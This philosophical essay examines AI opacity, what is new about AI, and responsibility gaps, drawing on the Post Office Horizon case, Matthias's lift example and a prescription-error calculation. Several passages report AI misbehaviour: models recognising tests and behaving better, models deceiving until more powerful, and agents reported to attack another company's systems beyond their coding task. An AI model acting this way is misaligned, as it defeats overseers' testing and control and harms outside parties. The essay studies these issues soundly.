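Nissenbaum's barriers fit the case quite well, with one important exception. Many hands were involved, since Fujitsu maintained the software, the Post Office ran the branches and the prosecutions, and lawyers and expert witnesses presented the results in court. Engineers fixed bugs one at a time, while the Post Office went on telling courts that the system was reliable. Its contracts passed the cost of errors to subpostmasters, which protected the Post Office even better than a licence that disclaims liability. The exception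 is that for years those in authority trusted the computer and blamed the subpostmasters, which did much more damage than the usual excuse of blaming the computer.

People share the blame with the computer. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that the first version had not been remotely robust. These faults could lead to imprisonment only if people ignored or concealed them. The Ministry of Justice also pointed to a human failing when it announced its review of the presumption, warning of miscarriages of justice "if evidence is not thoroughly interrogated".

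Parliament quashed most of the convictions in a single Act in May 2024. The Act did not cover about 100 benefit fraud prosecutions that the Department for Work and Pensions had brought with the Post Office's support. In July 2026 Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that the department was reviewing them slowly. The lawyers involved may never have to answer for their part. Rose (2026), in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*, reports that the board advising on compensation for victims doubts whether the profession's regulators have the powers to investigate those lawyers.

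The presumption has lasted longer than the convictions. The ministry closed its call for evidence in April 2025 and promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". Later, after a member of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to change the rule, the minister Lord Stockwood spoke of bringing the issue to a "logical conclusion". Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* described this as a sign that the rule might soon be dropped, but the rule was still in force at that point.

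Bringing back section 69 unchanged would cause problems, because prosecutors now rely on computer records, including text messages and emails, in almost every kind of case. The ministry therefore suggested that any new rule should apply only to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an AI system's output, and not to material that a device merely records. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, although a breathalyser also uses software to calculate its result.

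## What, if anything, is new about AI?

People have used steam engines, medicines and farm animals without fully understanding them, and Thompson's circuit worked although nobody had designed its parts. Using something without knowing how it works is therefore not new, but Amodei may still be right that something about AI has no precedent. He stresses that nobody directly designs the mechanisms inside a trained model.

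Other features of AI might also be new. Developers can inspect every weight and still not know what it does. One model has so many uses that tests cover only a few of them. Models can act on their own and may behave differently during a test. New versions come out before researchers have finished studying the old ones. Companies also employ teams to investigate their own products.

### Five technologies compared

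The table compares a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) with four older technologies. Most rows have a date because people often understood the technology better later.

| | Scientific principle | Procedure for making it | Mechanism behind a given output | Behaviour in a given situation | Safe limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine, 1800 | Partly known; no theory of heat and work | Known | Known | Mostly predictable | Poorly known; boilers burst |
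| Aspirin, 1950 | Mostly unknown | Known | Unknown | Predictable for most patients | Partly known; nobody had linked it to Reye's syndrome |
| Bred sheep, 1800 | Unknown | Known by experience | Unknown | Familiar from long experience | Mostly known, apart from hidden inherited faults |
| Large hand-written software | Known | Known | Traceable with the code and enough time | Mostly predictable in tested uses | Partly known; bugs appear in untried conditions |
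| Frontier AI model, 2026 | Partly known; no mature theory of generalisation | Known | Known only in fragments | Average error predictable, new situations much less so | Poorly known |

These are rough judgements, but every gap in the bottom row also appears in a row above it. A shepherd in 1800 knew even less about the inside of a sheep than a developer knows about the inside of a model. But the shepherd could rely on thousands of years of experience with sheep, and doctors in 1950 had half a century of experience with aspirin. A frontier model is unusual because its developers have neither an explanation of how it works nor a long track record.

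### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument from design more forcefully than Amodei. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is called "Grown, Not Crafted", and in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* they write that AIs "violate many assumptions that people usually take for granted" about human inventions.

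Their example of a crafted machine is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another online supplement, says that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant, because they would not have put in a part without knowing what it did. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that language models are different because people understand only the process that tunes them.

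This contrast is fair as far as the mechanism goes. But Deep Blue's engineers could not have predicted its moves against Kasparov, or they could have beaten him themselves. They could explain a move afterwards because they had written the program.

People have also been growing things for much longer than they have been building chess computers, and Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that human beings themselves "were grown, not crafted". A developer relies on the procedure more than a breeder does, because the developer starts with random numbers rather than a working sheep, but Thompson also started with random strings. Language models were not the first trained networks on the market either. By 1998 a network that LeCun and his colleagues had developed at Bell Labs was reading several million bank cheques a day. Growing and crafting are different in kind, then,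 but AI was not the first technology to be grown. What is new is that products used by over a billion people now rely mostly on the part that was grown.

### Do people know best what they have made?

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that people tend to assume somebody understands any human-made object. Someone who cannot explain how a toaster works, for example, assumes that the manufacturer can.

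Philosophers call the idea behind this "maker's knowledge." Thomas Hobbes argued in 1656 that people can prove things in geometry because they draw the lines and figures themselves, and that they can do the same in politics "because we make the commonwealth ourselves." He thought they could be less certain about natural objects because they did not make them and had to guess at the causes from the effects. In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico expressed a similar idea as *verum factum*, roughly that the true and the made are the same. He thought only God fully understands nature, because God made it.

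Hobbes thought makers have this special knowledge when the construction is entirely in their own power, so that they only have to work out the consequences of what they did. Neither bread nor a trained model is made that way, so neither is a counterexample. A baker leaves part of the work to yeast, and bakers made bread for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed, around 1860, that living yeast causes fermentation. A developer leaves most of the work to a training procedure and cannot work out the consequences in advance. The blogger segyges observes that nobody can read the training code and determine what poem the finished network will write.

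By Hobbes' standard, developers made the architecture and the training procedure, which they know well. They caused the mechanism to exist but did not make it. His principle still holds, though it applies to much less of a language model than of a steam engine.

Vico's later work gives developers more hope. In his *New Science*, first published in 1725, he argued that people can understand human institutions because people made them, even though they seldom meant to. He wrote that men who wanted only to satisfy their lust ended up founding marriage and the family. He thought we can still understand such institutions because we can find the principles behind them in our own minds.

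A language model can learn from human writing to write like us without learning to work like us, so we may not be able to understand it by looking to our own minds. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 without carrying the 1, but its explanation described carrying it. A person who guessed its method from how people add would have made the same mistake.

### Inspection and testing

A developer can look up every weight in a model and still be unable to explain the model. The nearest precedent comes from biology. In 1986 researchers published a wiring diagram of a tiny worm with 302 neurons, and decades later researchers still could not fully explain how the wiring produces the worm's behaviour. Among things people have built, the nearest is Thompson's circuit, whose 1,800 ones and zeros would fit on a page. The difference between that circuit and a language model with billions of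 weights is huge, but it is one of degree.

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opacity, and later told the UK Parliament the same. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, interpretability researchers promptly rejected the claim, and a partner at the firm admitted under questioning that it was untrue. LeCun was among those who signed the statement.

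Yudkowsky and Soares also describe one of the field's successes. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce studied a small model that wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Some of its internal activity was of a kind associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and in a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity associated with dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but remarked that fixing the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial.

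Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Amodei is more hopeful. In 2025 he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. Neither forecast is based on a measurement, but all three treat opacity as something research can reduce. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" in the index to their online resources when asked whether intelligence is understandable in principle.

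Until then, developers depend on tests, and a language model has far more possible uses than they can try. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word prompts. Nearly all are nonsense, but nobody could test more than a tiny share of the rest.

Ordinary programs can have enormous numbers of inputs too. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, about 3 × 10³⁸. A few tests are enough because a programmer can read the code and see that it treats every pair the same way. Nobody can do this with a language model, so a good answer to one question is weaker evidence about the next. The number of uses is a difference of degree, but for this reason it matters more than it did with earlier software.

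In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that however many questions developers train a model on, there is always "a long tail" of others, and a model that had seemed brilliant may suddenly look stupid. LeCun is a long-standing critic of language models, but developers have missed even fairly obvious cases. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives two examples. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had expected people to stop after a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures.

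Narrow tools can fail this way too. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had looked accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help to warn a doctor who already suspects it.

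### Acting alone and noticing tests

Machines acted without human direction long before AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new limits, including automatic halts to trading. An AI agent can do many more kinds of things than a trading program can, but this too is a difference of degree.

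It is harder to find a precedent for a machine that behaves differently when tested, without its makers having intended it to. The obvious candidate is Volkswagen's diesel cars, but Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that detected emissions tests. That software, which American regulators revealed in 2015, turned the pollution controls fully on when it recognised test conditions and relaxed them on the road.

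A stranger case comes from an experiment with evolving computer programs, years before ChatGPT. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made his programs copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment. Although nobody had designed them to pass his test, some of the programs evolved to recognise that environment, stop copying themselves while they were in it, and resume copying quickly outside.

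AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result. This has a laboratory precedent, but I-beams, pills and steam engines cannot do it. Among products on general sale, it is probably the clearest difference in kind between AI and earlier machines. It is less strange if we compare models with people, who also behave better when someone is watching. According to Axios, developers now test a model much as they would test a person, by giving it a task and watching what it does.

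### New versions and research teams

Software companies have released frequent updates for decades, so the pace of AI model releases is not new in itself. But when a programmer changes a hand-written program, a colleague can get a list of the changed lines and concentrate on those. Further training can change every weight in a model, and nobody could work out from a list of the changed weights which behaviour to check.

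Understanding how a product works can reduce the need to test it again. Flu vaccine manufacturers change the strains almost every year, and regulators have generally not required a new effectiveness trial each time, because they know how the vaccine works and have long experience with earlier versions. AI developers have less reason to assume that an old test result still holds. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing whether its alignment methods hold up, wrote that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", according to Axios.

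Axios also reports, incorrectly, that leading companies had never before created entire divisions to understand what they had made. In 1909 General Electric hired the chemist Irving Langmuir for its research laboratory, where he investigated why the company's light bulbs turned black inside. He found that tungsten was evaporating from the filament, and slowed the evaporation by filling the bulb with an unreactive gas. Drug companies also employ scientists to work out how their own medicines act. AI companies do, however, have an unusually large amount left to find out about their products.

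### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that complex, less intelligible models make it hard to anticipate every condition in which they will be used, and that this is a major reason why organisations adopt them slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals would do, such as whether they would commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Amodei likewise writes that companies avoid AI in many high-stakes settings because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour.

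They differ from Amodei over how much the ignorance matters. They argue that a technology does good or harm when people put it to use, so people can control it from outside without knowing how it works. An operator can give a system access only to what it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible, or install an automatic cut-off. They expect competition to tempt some companies into neglecting safety, as it did in earlier industries such as American steamboats, but think regulation can deal with this as it did then.

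Some readers have misunderstood the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor think we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they never meant that AI was mundane or its effects predictable, and that they are not dividing technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They add that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made clear that they disagree with talk of superintelligence.

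Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to pursue aims that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations do not hand important decisions to an untried system. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

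This works well against a machine that fails openly, but not against one that behaves well only until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and point out that defenders can examine a model's internal workings. That advantage depends on understanding those workings, which developers say they do not. There is some evidence that examining a model can help. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools. But those teams knew there was a fault to look for, and Lindsey and colleagues warned that an inspection that finds nothing could easily have missed a harmful aim.

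Controls outside the model can also fail. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to be solving a coding test attacked another company's systems, although one of them had noted that this was outside the task. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the agents should never have had the access to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that developers will keep making such mistakes, which will matter more as models become more capable.

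Amodei hopes for a kind of brain scan for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares support interpretability research and once urged a foundation to spend a billion dollars on it, but they warn that being able to read what is happening inside an AI does not automatically let you change it "to your liking". Similarly, a doctor may see a tumour on a scan but be unable to remove it.

The dispute is partly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, treats this as central, and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay hardly discussed it. They replied in their guide that a better design would not remove obstacles outside the system, such as laws, clinical trials and slow-moving organisations. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that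 this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

By 2026 the point in that footnote had become part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk in July, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a break with the past, for instance through self-improvement. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first item on its agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They still think human institutions will limit the pace of change, and treat alignment as one defence among many. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. That result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

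## Does not understanding a machine excuse the people who built or used it?

Wiener thought that people who start a machine they cannot follow should be all the more careful before they switch it on. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, came to a more troubling conclusion about machines that go on learning while people use them. He argued that when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame. His argument goes roughly as follows:

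1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do. The operator answers for a machine that behaves as the manual says, and the maker answers for one that does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules in use, in response to what happens around it.
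4. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
5. So neither of them is responsible for what it does in that case.

Common knowledge can take the place of a written manual. Everyone knows how a candle works, so people who burn down their own house with one have only themselves to blame. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

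Matthias's clearest example is a group of lifts in an office tower. Lift companies were already selling software that learned a building's traffic by trial and error. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software might learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and it would have to relearn when the conference ended. Any system that learns this way will make errors, even if it is well built. It might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting at great cost to her company. The building's manager would have done nothing unusual. The manufacturer might even be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the software had changed its own settings since it was installed.

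Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap. He does not think giving them up is realistic, because simpler programs cannot manage tasks such as exploring planets or diagnosing disease automatically.

Matthias accepts that accidents without a culprit are nothing new. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, when each radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society covers the loss through taxes or insurance. He expected learning machines to make such cases much more common and to bring them into people's homes. For instance, a robot dog might learn that galloping saves its battery and run into a child.

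### Which kind of ignorance matters?

Matthias combines two kinds of ignorance. He calls neural networks black boxes because nobody can look inside one and read what it has learned, which is ignorance of the mechanism. He also says nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, and his conclusion depends on this second kind of ignorance.

If John makes Mary fall off a treadmill, he can be to blame even if he doesn't know how its motor works. Similarly, a doctor in 1950 who gave a small child fifty aspirin tablets could not have excused himself by saying that nobody knew how aspirin relieved pain, because he knew that so large a dose was poisonous.

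Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, similarly distinguish control over what a system does from understanding of how it does it, but they think that losing either weakens responsibility. In their example, engineers decide that a self-driving car will be able to overtake, but have trouble understanding how it will use that ability. How the car will use it is partly a question of what it will do on the road, so their "how" includes some of the car's behaviour as well as its mechanism.

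Even so, they are right that the mechanism matters to engineers. An engineer who knows why a brake holds can be confident that it will hold on a hill where nobody has tried it. The developer of a trained model cannot reason like this and has to rely much more on tests. This makes harm harder to foresee, but it does not excuse a developer who could have foreseen it in some other way.

### Models that do not learn in use

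Matthias's third premise is not true of many current models. A typical chatbot's weights stay the same while people talk to it. They change only when the developer changes them, which may include training a later version on those conversations. Some products save notes about a user and add them to the text the model reads, but this does not change the weights.

Matthias distinguishes networks that finish training before people use them from networks that keep learning during use. People can test the first kind once training ends, but the second kind may have changed by the time they finish testing it. Porter and colleagues explain that this matters for safety because regulators often approve a type of vehicle after examining one example, assuming that the thousandth will behave like the first. Identical copies of a fixed model fit that assumption quite well. Two cars that each learned from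 their own journeys would gradually come to behave differently, and engineers would find it hard to tell a design fault from something one car had learned on the road.

The developer of a fixed model cannot use the lift manufacturer's excuse that the product changed after the sale, but it can truthfully say that it could not predict the model's answer to a prompt nobody had tried. Matthias's argument therefore still works if we change the third premise to say that nobody can work out, from the design or tests, what the machine will do in every new situation.

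In that form, though, the argument applies equally to machines that don't learn, such as a boiler in 1830 or an old payroll program that nobody fully understands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise point out that bureaucracies and companies could harm people without any one person clearly being at fault long before machines could learn. They think AI makes the problem worse because it makes already complicated organisations harder to understand.

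### Releasing a machine that may fail

The obvious reply to Matthias is that a developer who knows a system is unpredictable and releases it anyway is responsible for taking that risk. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, compares this to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She cannot control the car at that moment, but most people would hold her responsible because she chose to drive knowing she might have a seizure. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who uses an autonomous weapon and to the owner of a self-driving car. They cannot know which accident will happen or when, but they know that such machines can kill civilians or hit cyclists.

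The comparison shows that people can be responsible for something they could not control at the time. However, knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Every driver knows they might hit a cyclist, but we do not blame a careful driver who is suddenly dazzled by the sun. Nor would we blame a driver who had gone years without a seizure and whose doctor had told her it was safe to drive. The driver in the example deserves blame only if her risk of a seizure was too high to impose on other people.

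To see what a developer can foresee, suppose that pharmacies use an AI system to read prescriptions, and that it gets the dose wrong once in 10,000 uses. If they use it 5 million times a year, the expected number of wrong doses is

5,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 500

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about √500, or 22, so in 95% of years there will be between about 455 and 545 errors. The chance of a year without any is about 1 in 10²¹⁷. The developer could therefore have foreseen that hundreds of patients would get the wrong dose, even though it could not have foreseen the error in any particular patient's prescription.

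The errors may not be independent, because every pharmacy uses the same model. If it misreads the name of a new drug, it may make the same mistake at every pharmacy. The long-run average would still be 500, but there might be a few dozen errors one year and thousands the next. This makes the system more dangerous and gives the developer another reason to expect trouble.

Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind in a footnote. If 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he wrote, that does not rule out errors, so it is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question." He is right if the question is who should have prevented one particular error. But the developer's main decision was whether to sell the system at all, and the overall results matter most for that decision.

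Statistics also weaken his second premise, because a manual can be useful without predicting every case. The leaflet in a packet of pills cannot predict whether a particular patient will get a rash, but in Europe it lists how common each side effect is, with "rare" meaning between one patient in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Doctors and patients can use this to decide whether to take the risk. If the developer of the prescription system told pharmacies its error rate, the pharmacies would share responsibility for using it without a second check, whereas most of the responsibility would stay with a developer who hid the rate. Matthias half accepts this, since he says in another footnote that the lift company might be responsible for selling its lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but it matters most to a developer deciding whether to release a product.

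The calculation does not show that selling the system was wrong, because that depends partly on how many mistakes pharmacists working alone would have made with the same prescriptions. If they would have made 2,000, the system prevents 1,500 mistakes, and it might be wrong to withhold it. If they would have made only 100, the system adds 400. The calculation also does not show who in the company deserves blame, or whether anyone owes the 500 patients something even if nobody was at fault.

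According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would accept some accidents for which nobody is to blame. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and Simpson and Müller think we can treat AI the same way if developers make the risk as low as technically feasible and limit the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, which engineers have for bridges but nobody has settled for AI.

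### When ignorance is someone's fault

The developer in the example may not know the system's error rate. Suppose it tried the system on 1,000 prescriptions before the launch and found no mistakes. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass a test of that size about nine times out of ten, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.90. The developer would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A developer that expects 5 million uses should not find 1,000 clean results very reassuring, and any statistician could have explained this to it.

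Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. To blame the company for an error it did not know about, we look back to when it could have found out. This is called tracing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls responsibility derivative when someone did not meet the conditions for it at the time but did at a suitable earlier time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier choice a "benighting act" because it leaves the person in the dark. John's was throwing away the treadmill's booklet, and the company's was stopping after 1,000 tests.

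People can be to blame for harm they did not directly cause. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) gives the example of someone who sabotages another person's car and is indirectly responsible for the crash. A self-driving car has no driver to blame, but its engineers may have been negligent. The paper also argues that people cannot escape blame by having a machine do wrong for them, because they are to blame for setting it up that way.

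Tracing is harder to defend when the person could not have foreseen the later harm when making the earlier choice. Manuel Vargas raised this objection using the example of Jeff, a boy who decides to become brash and selfish to be popular. It works, and years later, as a manager, he lays people off without noticing that he is being cruel. At fifteen he could not have foreseen those layoffs. Timpe (2011) replies in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that the problem is much less serious once we look more closely at what responsibility requires people to know. Other philosophers think it is enough that Jeff could have foreseen treating somebody badly. Courts face a similar question when they decide what a defendant should have foreseen. The company's case is easier than Jeff's because the company could foresee wrong doses before it sold any copies.

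Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman think that blameless ignorance is much more common than people suppose. If the manager who approved the 1,000 tests sincerely believed that they were enough, then on their view we can blame her only if her ignorance was her own fault. Perhaps she had skipped a statistics course because she thought it was only for beginners. Then we must ask whether she was to blame for that mistake, and so on. We can blame her only if this leads back to a choice that she made while believing it was wrong, all things considered. Rosen and Zimmerman think that most wrongdoers never made such a choice, or at least that other people can seldom tell whether they did. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, explains that such a manager may still have acted wrongly, but he doubts that we are entitled to blame her.

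Rosen and Zimmerman's view would excuse AI developers more often than one might expect. The developers' public warnings show that they know their systems are risky, but an executive can know this and still sincerely believe it is right to release a model, perhaps because a less careful company would otherwise release one first. On their view, the executive then has an excuse, unless that belief resulted from something the executive did knowing it was wrong.

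Most philosophers who discuss this argument reject it, though they disagree about where it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their replies. Alexander Guerrero argues that people can deserve blame for going ahead with something they suspect might be wrong. His reply would cover an executive who had doubts but not one who had none.

William FitzPatrick gives the example of Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who has no doubt that his methods are acceptable. FitzPatrick would blame him if his ignorance came from faults such as arrogance or laziness and he had a fair chance to know better. Neil Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect Potter to correct a fault he does not see as one. If Levy is right, people can escape blame because they are too arrogant to have doubts, which is hard to accept.

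Others say that people can be to blame for failing to notice something they should and could have noticed. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy defends a version of this view and argues that Rosen and Zimmerman's approach depends on too narrow an idea of control. In an example from George Sher, a mother collecting her children from school has to sort out an unexpected dispute and forgets that she left the dog in a hot van. She bears the dog no ill will and made no earlier choice that was obviously wrong, yet most people think she is at fault. An engineer who turns off a safety filter for a test, gets called away and forgets to turn it back on is in much the same position.

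I think this is closest to how people judge professionals. McLean used a similar standard in the *Virginia* case in 1851, when he asked what a skillful engineer would have done. But the standard depends on what skillful people know. If no developer could have foreseen a failure, none is at fault for not foreseeing it. They may still be at fault for selling the product if what they did know showed that it was too dangerous.

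### Harms nobody imagined

Wrong doses are easy to foresee because everyone knows to look for them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that there may be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Such consequences are more likely with a general-purpose model than with a system that only reads prescriptions, and developers cannot measure the rate of a fault that nobody has thought of.

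A machine's makers can foresee that something unexpected will go wrong, but that isn't enough to blame them. If it were, almost every inventor would deserve blame, including the engineers who filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons. Those engineers presumably knew that new chemicals can have unexpected effects. But to blame them fairly, we would have to say what they should have done differently, and in the 1930s they had no good reason to investigate the ozone layer.

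Some precautions work even when nobody can guess what will go wrong. A developer can release a model to a small group first, collect reports of problems and make sure it can withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw it, because other people will have copies. A developer that skips these steps may deserve blame even if the harm surprises everyone. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse as reports of a problem accumulate. Matthias's lift company could not have foreseen the first long wait, but after ten complaints from the same building it could no longer claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

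### Four responsibility gaps

Matthias was writing about blame, but people want other things from those responsible for a machine, such as an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
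| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | A doctor who relied on an AI system cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to a public forum | A government bases its decisions on a private company's AI system |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | Engineers or managers think only about the technical benefits of AI |

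Not understanding how a machine works matters much more for the second gap than for the first. If a diagnostic system is right 99 times out of 100, a doctor has good grounds for trusting it, but she still can't tell a patient why it diagnosed him with cancer.

The gap in public accountability has more to do with organisations. When a government automates decisions about benefits, for example, the officials who used to meet applicants lose much of their discretion to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public seldom sees. Some work for companies that will not disclose how their systems work. A government could partly close this gap by requiring disclosure in its contracts.

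Active responsibility concerns what people do before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that protecting users' privacy is not her job. She may fully understand the technology, so explaining it better would not help.

Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that there are real gaps in accountability and active responsibility, but not in culpability. This fits the prescription example, where somebody decided to sell the system and we can ask whether that decision was reasonable. Even if it was, there may be nobody who can explain to the patients what went wrong.

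### Is "responsibility gap" the right concept?

People also speak of a gap when somebody is to blame but nobody can work out who. The Cambridge handbook chapter illustrates the difference with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep, nobody checked the doors, and the designers had not given the captain a light to show whether they were open. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to decide how much each had contributed. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed gap with AI consists of this difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, and the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group.

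Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is hard to find out who is to blame. A control misalignment exists when control over a machine does not lie with the people who should have it. An example would be a safety driver who has to answer for a self-driving car but has no time to take the wheel.

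In their earlier paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the old concept of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent does, but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap. They think people believe in gaps partly because they imagine a human in the machine's place. We would blame a soldier who had killed those civilians, so when a weapon kills them we feel that a culprit is missing.

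This argument works against their definition but not really against Matthias, who said that blaming anyone in such cases would be unjust. That is compatible with calling the harm an accident. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, agree that some harms are blameless, and hold that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the others. They disagree with Matthias mainly about how often we would find such a person if we looked more closely.

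Their practical proposal is more useful than the dispute over the definition. They think designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to keep a machine's risks within morally acceptable limits, which may be stricter for a machine than for a person. To know whether it has met that duty, a developer would have to find out, before selling its system, how often the system gives the wrong dose.

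## Can anyone be responsible when nobody was at fault?

Suppose the developer of the prescription system did everything right. It ran tens of thousands of tests and told pharmacies the error rate, and pharmacies that use the system make far fewer mistakes than before. About 500 patients a year still get the wrong dose. Nobody was careless, so nobody seems to deserve blame. But if the developer heard that one of these patients had nearly died, and replied only that the number of errors was within the expected range, most people would think the developer had missed something.

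Philosophers often discuss such cases using an example from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is sober, alert and obeying every rule runs over a child who dashes into the road. The driver is not at fault, but we would be appalled if he shrugged and drove on. Williams used the term "agent-regret" for the driver's sorrow at having done this himself, which a bystander who saw the same accident would not feel.

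### Taking responsibility for what a machine did

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that often nobody is to blame when an autonomous system does harm, but argues that its developers ought to take responsibility anyway. He compares them to parents at a family dinner whose child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, yet we expect them to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had not understood something about being parents.

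Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement. It arises when nobody can say exactly where one person's agency stops and another's behaviour begins. Developers are entangled with a trained model because they choose its data and reward and decide when its training is finished. They are also in the best position to correct it. Goetze thinks that after a harm they should apologise, offer compensation where they can, explain what happened and change the system, or in some cases give up that line of work. The entanglement also entitles them to some credit when the system does good.

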